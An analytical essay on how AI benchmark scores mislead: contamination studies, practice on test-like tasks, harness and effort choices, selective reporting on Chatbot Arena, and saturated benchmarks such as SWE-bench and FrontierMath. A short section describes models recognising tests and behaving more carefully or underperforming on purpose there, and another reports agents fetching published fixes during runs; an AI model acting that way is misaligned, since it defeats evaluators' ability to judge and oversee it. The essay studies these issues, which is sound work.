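Current programming agents show large drops of similar size on altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of 89 DeepSWE tasks, but 62.5% of versions with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, so its lead over DeepSeek shrank from 8 points to 5.5.

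The research group Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tasks as written from scratch and never merged into the public projects they concern. This limits contamination, so leaked solutions are not the obvious explanation here. The agents may have practised on similar tasks, or the altered tasks may be harder.

### Comparing old and new items

Test questions published after a model's training data ends cannot have leaked into that data. Researchers therefore check for leaks by comparing the model's scores on questions from before and after this cut-off. The method suits programming and mathematics competitions, which publish new problems with known dates.

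The results for recent models are mixed. *InteractBench* (2026) reports scores on competitive programming problems for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. As the researchers removed older problems year by year, the scores changed gradually, with no sudden drop. This is evidence against a large leak from one period, but it doesn't rule out leaks spread over many years.

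*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three models earned higher marks on competition problems from before their training cut-offs than on later ones. The average advantage was 1.01 marks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.44 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1. An advantage this uneven could change rankings. But only 20% of the problems came after Gemini's cut-off, which was the latest of the three, and problems vary in difficulty from year to year.

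The result also depends on how researchers write the questions. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on problems dated after their training cut-offs. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had another model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the algorithms that solve them, and the clear drop disappeared.

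They found a similar contrast with questions based on scientific papers. On 1,643 questions that a model had generated from mathematics and physics papers, eight models did no worse on papers from after their cut-offs, and on average did about 2 points better. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of some of the same papers, the three models they tested did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse after the cut-off, as judged by a language model. A model can probably use its memory of an abstract when a question copies a sentence from it, but has less to recognize in a newly written problem.

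A model may have seen the source material and still show no drop in score. This is partly reassuring, because leaked material distorts the relation between score and capability only if it raises the score. Rewriting the test items may remove much of the advantage that leaked material gives.

### A new test to match an old one

Another approach is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and keep it private. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built to match GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models, matching the originals in number of steps and size of answers.

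The comparison depends on how closely the new problems match GSM8K in difficulty, and several checks suggest the match is close. When shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication each did about equally well on both tests.

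Some later models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The gap appeared in almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and in most Mistral models, but hardly at all in the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had memorized part of it. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

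The results for leading models count against the view that high scores are mostly memorization. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the researchers doubted that the company had kept test items out of the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them.

A leak can raise a model's score only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model that can already solve 95% of a test can gain at most 5 points, while one that can solve 40% could gain up to 60. The small gap on school arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about harder benchmarks, where a leak could raise even the best models' scores by more. A matching test also wouldn't detect practice on similar problems, because that practice would raise both scores.

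### Contaminating a model on purpose

The methods so far try to infer from a finished model what was in its training data. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the training data themselves and measure its effect on the model's score.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no public information about which was right. A model without the leaked answers could only guess, so it would score about 25%. For each kind of task, Singh trained two versions of a model and gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. For every task, one model version had seen the answer and the other hadn't, so the tasks with and without leaked answers were equally difficult overall.

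Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. Of the two models, Gemma 4 31B gained more on database tasks and Mistral 7B gained more on Python tasks. Singh repeated each leaked record 32 times and chose how strongly the extra training affected the model, so these figures aren't estimates of contamination in ordinary models.

The gains were almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, so comparing scores on original and reworded questions would have missed nearly all of the contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite with MATH, where the gains vanished when they changed either the wording or the numbers. Their largest model had only 344 million parameters and had to recall whole solutions, while Singh's models needed to remember only which answer went with which task. How well altered questions detect contamination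 probably depends on what leaked.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether leaked test items also raise scores on items that did not leak. They trained three models on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Each leaked item had about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had found for MBPP. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model got worse during training.

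Gains of this kind are harder to detect, because holding back half of a benchmark does not protect that half if the other half leaks. They may also include some real improvement. In a separate experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%. When MuSR problems were used instead, its score on a related test did not rise, but that score had started near chance.

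### Whether the effect fades

A leaked item may matter little if the model is then trained on a great deal of other text. The main evidence comes from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), which measured training length against a standard rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. A small model whose training data contained 12 copies of each item had an 18-point accuracy advantage on those items after twice the standard amount of training, but no detectable advantage after 15 times the standard amount.

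They then added four copies of test items to the training of OLMo-7B, a larger model, and its accuracy on those items rose by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Many current models train for well over the standard amount, so a few copies of a test early in pre-training may have no detectable effect on the score. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the main experiment and found that the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after a long period of further training.

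The advantage a model gets from leaked test questions can fade during pre-training and then return after post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, added five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the start of a training run of 25 billion tokens. By the end of the run, the contaminated model scored almost the same as a clean one. They then gave both models the same post-training, without any test items, and in most cases the contaminated model moved ahead by more than 2 points. After reinforcement learning, it was also somewhat better on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of the gain was a real improvement in ability.

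Timing matters as well. Items that leak into post-training data, as ZebraLogic's did, arrive when little training remains in which to forget them.

### Accident and incentive

Leaked test items can raise scores, but an accidental leak is not a Lucas break because it isn't a response to rewards. Contamination can also increase without such a response. A benchmark that has been public for five years has more copies on the web than a new one, and a larger training set will contain more of them. Spiesberger and colleagues think the contamination they found was probably accidental. That is plausible even for a lab that tries to keep test items out, because standard filters are weak.

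Differences between labs suggest that their choices matter too. All four developers in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* could draw on the same public web, yet the share of HumanEval that their models recited ranged from 7% to 96%. One lab may have filtered its data more carefully, or another may have included a copy of the test without noticing, and either could happen without labs responding to rewards. The increase in apparent hidden rules from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro is closer to what the Lucas argument predicts because it is a change over time, but it involves only one pair of models and its cause is unknown.

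Better evidence would link leaks to how much a benchmark score is worth to labs. ERNIE reproduced 80% of GsM8K but none of MATH-500 or HellaSwag, though all three are public. If labs' models consistently reproduced more of the benchmarks that customers care about than of equally old and accessible ones, incentives would be a more likely cause. Even then, leaks would be only part of how labs respond to those incentives, since they can also train models on similar tasks.

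## Practice on the task, tuned test conditions and selective reporting

A lab can raise a model's benchmark score without training on any of the benchmark's items. It can train the model on similar tasks, choose favourable test conditions, or test many versions and publish only the best result. The effect on the relation between score and capability depends less on the size of the gain than on how much of it carries over to other work.

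### Giving older models the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what happens when developers use their knowledge of a test's tasks during training. A developer might add questions and answers to the pre-training text, or choose a data mixture based on its benchmark results. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test items themselves.

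They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. Then they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the computing power below which a model can only guess, r is the accuracy of guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

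The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared because the older models gained far more from the practice, as one would expect if the newer models had already had plenty of it.

As a check, they recreated the gap by training copies of the older models on the practice material. These copies beat the originals by about as much as newer models had. After both groups were trained further on the same material, this lead disappeared too.

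| Comparison | Test | Lead before equal practice (points) | Lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with practice over those without | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer models over older ones | ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
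| Newer models over older ones | HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows help to identify what the newer models had learned. On ARC (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag, testers normally don't show the model a list of options. They check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one. On MMLU, which normally lists the options, the lead shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers removed the list.

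So the newer models' advantage on MMLU was mostly skill at multiple-choice questions. It carried over to other multiple-choice tests, but not to the same questions in another format. Few people need a model that picks from four options, and anyone who used MMLU scores to estimate knowledge would have overrated the newer models by about 7 points. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through arithmetic problems is closer to something people want a model to do, and the experiment did not measure whether the improvement extended to other kinds of reasoning.

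Models had also practised to different degrees, which affects rankings. Before the models were given equal practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 models. The Pythia models, trained on a curated collection with little test-like material, scored no better than chance. After equal practice, all three families followed much the same curve.

The comparison does not show that progress since 2023 was illusory, because it holds computing power constant, and models trained with more computing power still scored higher after equal practice. It also leaves out savings in running costs. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computing power to train but is much more expensive to run. The timing does not show that labs were responding to rewards for high scores either, since they may have added question-and-answer data to make models easier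 to use.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, got a similar result for models fine-tuned to reason about mathematics. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, first on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. Models trained on only half of the questions did almost as well on the other half, so the method was not just fitting them to particular questions.

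According to their developers' papers, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. The gap almost vanished once every model, including the base, had the same practice on the task. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept its lead. It was trained on a stronger model's solutions, which may have given it something that brief practice could not.

These fine-tuned models are better at mathematics than the base model. But much of the difference was easy to reproduce, so the 27 points are poor evidence that fine-tuning improved the models' reasoning in general.

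### Training environments that resemble benchmarks

For agents, practice usually takes place in a reinforcement-learning environment, which combines tasks with a harness and a rule for rewarding success. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) describes environments as reusable for both evaluation and training. Chris Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, call them central to how leading labs train models. They cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

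In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described how the tests can shape this training. He said researchers want good results when a model comes out, so they ask what training would help and "take inspiration from the evals". He thought that people do this inadvertently, and that, if models generalize poorly, it could explain much of the gap between test results and practical usefulness. His conjecture is close to the Lucas argument, but he gave no measurements to support it.

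Developers can check such environments for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. The researchers looked for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of check can find copied items but can't measure how much a model has gained from practising the same kind of work.

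To measure that, researchers train a model in one environment and test it in others. For *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-support department for a computer parts shop. They trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks, and its pass rate on 150 new tasks from the same environment rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on three outside benchmarks, by 4.5% on a test of calling software functions, 7.4% on the retail part of τ²-bench and 6.8% on Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications.

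These results count against the view that practice helps only on the test it imitates. But the retail tasks in τ²-bench are also customer service, so that gain was on tasks similar to the training. The researchers work for Surge AI, which develops such environments, and they did not train the same model in a less realistic environment to test whether realism caused the gains.

Carry-over can be much weaker. *SEAL* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on BFCL V3, a benchmark for tool use, and tested them with tools that had not appeared in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tests by only about one point. The paper's own method, which targets general kinds of failure such as changing something without checking it first, produced gains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large. The paper ran each condition only once, but the contrast suggests that two labs could train on the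 same benchmark and produce models with different amounts of useful skill.

### Practice as ordinary engineering

Many developers would see nothing wrong with any of this. If a benchmark describes useful work well, training towards it is just building to a specification. An engineer who wants an agent to handle refunds, for example, writes refund tasks, measures how often the agent fails and trains it until it fails less.

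Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a related argument using the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train in general.

This defence is persuasive about whether labs should practise, but it is less helpful to someone interpreting a score. Suppose practice raises a model's score by 10 points and its wider capability by 5. The practice was useful, but a buyer who relies on the earlier example's slope of 0.8 will expect capability to rise by 8. The score misleads the buyer even though nobody cheated, and more practice of the same kind will make the error larger.

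### Harnesses

A lab can also raise an agent's score through its choice of harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The effect may be shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for the newer Opus 4 and 4.5. The newer range combines two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

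Most comparisons of this kind rest on a single run in each harness, but scores vary even between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten runs of one setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three common harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated runs under the same conditions. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched harness and when they reran the same one.

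No harness was best for every model. Liu and Han compared each pair of harnesses on four models, using a larger set of 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the choice of harness had little effect on accuracy for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

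But a lab needs only one harness that suits its own model. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 60% of the hardest tasks in OpenCode and 46% in mini-SWE-agent. With Qwen3.8-27B, however, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that had reached the length limit. A lab that tries several harnesses and reports the best result can therefore gain a lot for some models and almost nothing for others.

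The choice of harness may affect model rankings more outside programming. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how well rankings agree across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

A gain from a harness carries over to customers who use the same harness, so for a customer who uses Claude Code, the relevant score is the one obtained in Claude Code. A gain from a harness written for one benchmark does not carry over, because that harness is of no use elsewhere. Training can also tie a model to a harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records of one harness lost as much as 29 points in another.

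Internet access is also part of the test conditions. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network. Looking up a fix is sensible in practice, but it doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

### Computing effort, attempts and scoring rules

Many models let the user choose how much computing effort to spend on each answer. Mehta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on their customer-support tasks at several settings. It passed 22.1% of them with no setting specified, 26.2% at high effort and 30.8% at maximum effort. These scores would rank it fourth, third and first, respectively, against the other models' best listed scores.

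Extra effort probably helps a model with many kinds of work, unlike practice on a narrow format. A customer who pays for maximum effort gets the performance that the score measures. The score is misleading when a lab publishes it for maximum effort but most customers use a cheaper setting.

Extra attempts can have a larger effect. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Users benefit from this increase only if they can tell which attempt worked. A programmer with good tests often can, but someone who asked for legal advice may have no way to check.

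In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pooled ten public submissions to GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that ask agents to make software run faster. On 384 of 450 tasks, at least one submission matched or beat the expert solution. This is the best possible case, in which a user runs all ten agents and always picks the best answer.

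Chen and colleagues also found that the scoring rule affects how submissions rank. Eight submissions appeared on both benchmarks, and the two official rankings ordered 9 of the 28 pairs differently. Under SWE-fficiency's rule, a submission's ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. A lab would therefore climb that leaderboard more by avoiding a few very slow results than by improving a typical one.

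### The model launches of September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, four companies released new models and published their scores on DeepSWE, the programming benchmark with tasks written from scratch. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. By these scores, Meta had the best programming model and Anthropic's was far behind.

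Marie (2026) explains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* why the figures do not support that ranking. The companies tested their models under different conditions, which they only partly disclosed. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. Some of OpenAI's comparison figures for other benchmarks matched Anthropic's exactly, which suggests that OpenAI copied them. The top three DeepSWE scores are also within 1.7 points of one another, and repeated runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by more than that.

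Two companies sometimes published very different figures for the same model. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own older model Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, Anthropic reported 19.6% and Meta reported 46.7%. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 68.3%.

Different benchmark versions, harnesses or computing budgets are more likely causes of this pattern than deliberate unfairness to rivals, which would not explain why Meta reported a much higher AutomationBench score for Opus 5 than Anthropic did. Marie's main concern is that a company may search for the best configuration for its new model while using older or lower-effort results for its competitors. A table of these results exaggerates the new model's lead even if every number in it is correct. If launches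 become more valuable and labs put more work into configuration, a lead of the same size will be weaker evidence of a better model.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting doesn't require changing a model or its test conditions. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LM Arena. The site converts votes into scores with a statistical model in which an AI model of strength πᵢ beats one of strength πⱼ with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

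Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled the live site to identify unreleased models listed under false names. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A lab could test many variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

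How much a lab gains this way is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

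Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. As the operators pointed out, the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a lab can still benefit from noise by keeping the better result. With margins of about 21 points on each score, the better of two identical entries will be about 6 points too high on average.

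The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The operators argue that any substantial gain from testing variants must come from a better model, and that helping labs find their best model is good. That is right if "better" means more popular with the site's voters, but the more popular version may not be better at other work.

Suppose a lab's variants differ in capability with a standard deviation of 10 points, and in their particular appeal to Arena voters with an independent standard deviation of 20. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 45 points above the average variant, but only about 9 of those points reflect capability. New votes remove luck from the score but not the other 36 points, because voters really prefer that variant.

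Testing on the site also gives labs practice material. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure the value of this data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. They tested each copy on MMLU and on ArenaHard, which consists of 500 prompts from the site and uses a language model as the judge.

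| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion, because there is little reason to expect practice at conversation to teach a model more facts. Results on a different test of conversation would have been more informative.

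The Arena's operators object that ArenaHard is a different test and involves no human votes. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between the two. The Lucas critique applies to this evidence, because the correlation describes models as their developers trained them at the time and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

The operators also deny favouring large labs. They say that their testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider can submit variants as capacity allows, and that large labs submit more because they develop more models. They promised that if a lab had tested more than 10 variants at once, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. In an earlier reply, they had stressed that they publish only the score of the model a lab releases. The programmer Simon Willison answered that this missed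 the point, since a lab that can keep its lower scores unpublished has a strong incentive to keep submitting variants.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Test tasks often look artificial, with tidy instructions, invented companies or a familiar format, and the model may respond to these signs. It might be more careful, for example, or do less well on a task where its training made a low score advantageous. The lab need not have intended this, because training that rewards good behaviour in test-like settings can produce it by accident. In Lucas's terms, the lab and the model are then both agents whose behaviour depends on the rules. This change in behaviour matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model follows safety rules, since good behaviour that appears only under test conditions does not carry over to ordinary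 use. Keeping test items secret is not enough to prevent it, because a model can recognise the setting without having seen the question.

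## Two saturated benchmarks compared: SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Once a model solves nearly every benchmark item it can fairly be expected to solve, further points have to come from practice on the format, leaked answers or luck rather than from improving the model. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, both reached this stage in 2026. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench scores had stopped measuring programming ability, while FrontierMath scores rose as AI models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

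### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists six leading models that all scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same six scored between 19.1% and 57.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on GPQA and last on Terminal-Bench. The two tests measure different skills, but a buyer who saw only the GPQA scores would think the models were nearly interchangeable.

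Scores near a benchmark's ceiling carry little information about which of two similar models is more capable. If a model's expected score p follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as its capability rises, a small gain in capability raises the score in proportion to p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero near the top. The noise from having only n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks more slowly. The benchmark's power to separate two similar models depends on the ratio of the gain to the noise, which is proportional to √(np(1 − p)). Separating them as well at 95% as at 50% therefore takes about five times as many items, and at 99% it takes about 25 times as many.

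Faulty tasks make a benchmark saturate sooner. Suppose that 80 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, and that two models each solve 399 of the 420 sound tasks. If one model happens to pass the faulty tests on 10 tasks and the other on 30, they score 81.8% and 85.8%, and the four-point gap comes entirely from the faulty tasks.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes, and some of its problem reports were too vague. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three on each, and in August 2024 released 500 of those tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Some errors remained. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors.

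Scores on SWE-bench Verified became valuable to labs. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, says they appear regularly in launch posts and sales presentations. He also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, who had come to routinely use outside benchmark scores when choosing a model.

Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. On February 23, 2026, it reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) were seriously flawed.

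In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that were not in the problem report. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working solution fails if it gives the function another name. In 26 others, the tests checked for additional behaviour. A task from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests also cover two more that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had various other faults.

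OpenAI also found that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced a fix or the details of a task. OpenAI published examples of this but no count for each model, so outsiders cannot tell how many points memorization added to the scores.

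The company concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability. Its figures allow a more favorable interpretation. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score was 83.6%. Models would then have made fast progress, cutting their failures on sound tasks from 8.7 points to 2.7 in six months. But GPT-5.2's 31 successes suggest that models could pass some flawed tasks. The top model's score of 80.9% corresponds to 97% of the sound tasks if it passed none of the 82, or 89% if it passed 31, and it is unclear from the score alone which is closer.

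### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. Models recalled Pro's tasks less often and in less detail than Verified's, and none reproduced a complete fix word for word.

Leading models' scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month, compared with one point a month on Verified. OpenAI then audited Pro as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run each project's code assessed the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 as broken. In the other, software engineers, five to a task, classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public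 tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of Pro. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code. Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for publishing its conclusions about both benchmarks without the labels for individual tasks that others would need to check those conclusions.

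### Scoring 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score on Pro would be about 70%. The 80.3% score is possible partly because the broken tasks include some whose tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% there.

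But lax tests alone don't explain the score. The calculation below assumes that a model passes every sound task and every task with lax tests.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken because the tests are too lax | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks | 170 | 180 |
| Highest score if a model passes none of those | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| How many of those a model scoring 80.3% must have passed | 26 | 36 |

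So the leading model passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose instructions or tests should have hindered it, and more if it failed any sound tasks. Some of these passes may be legitimate, because a model can sometimes guess from the surrounding code which function name the maintainers would have chosen. Others may have come from memory or the commit history.

The reviewers may also have been too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. If 15% are unsolvable, a model could score 85% without passing any of them, so a score of 80.3% would need no special explanation. The audit describes the faulty tasks as testing whether a model can read the maintainers' minds or has memorized what they wrote.

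### What the audits show about targeting

Neither audit is evidence that labs deliberately trained for SWE-bench. A test that requires an unmentioned function name was already faulty when the benchmark appeared, so it is a failure of construct validity rather than a Lucas break. The recall also has an innocent explanation, since many labs train on public code anyway. OpenAI found it in models from all three labs, as one would expect if the labs had trained on the same public sources.

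But faulty tasks can change labs' incentives. In the earlier example with two kinds of effort, a unit of broad effort always added a point to the score. When most of the remaining unsolved tasks are faulty, it adds almost nothing, because even an excellent programmer can't reliably guess an unstated requirement. Detailed knowledge of the 12 Python projects in Verified still helps. A lab that wants one more point for its launch must then rely mainly on benchmark-specific methods, even if it never used them before.

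It is unknown whether any lab did this, because OpenAI audited tasks and not labs' decisions. The fast rise on Pro doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI gives only the scores at the start and end of the eight months. They don't show whether progress sped up after February, when OpenAI's recommendation made a high score on Pro more valuable. Running the same models on equally difficult tasks from other projects would give better evidence. If labs had begun to target Pro, scores on it should have risen more than scores on those tasks.

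### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with 300 unpublished problems in three tiers. The problems ranged from difficult undergraduate mathematics to questions a doctoral student might explore, and the leading models solved less than 2%. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems that mathematicians based on weeks of research in their own fields. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the top score at launch as about 5%. Epoch said on its website at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

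Models took little more than a year to solve nearly all of them. The 13% comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the 38% from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Revised | 88% |
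| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

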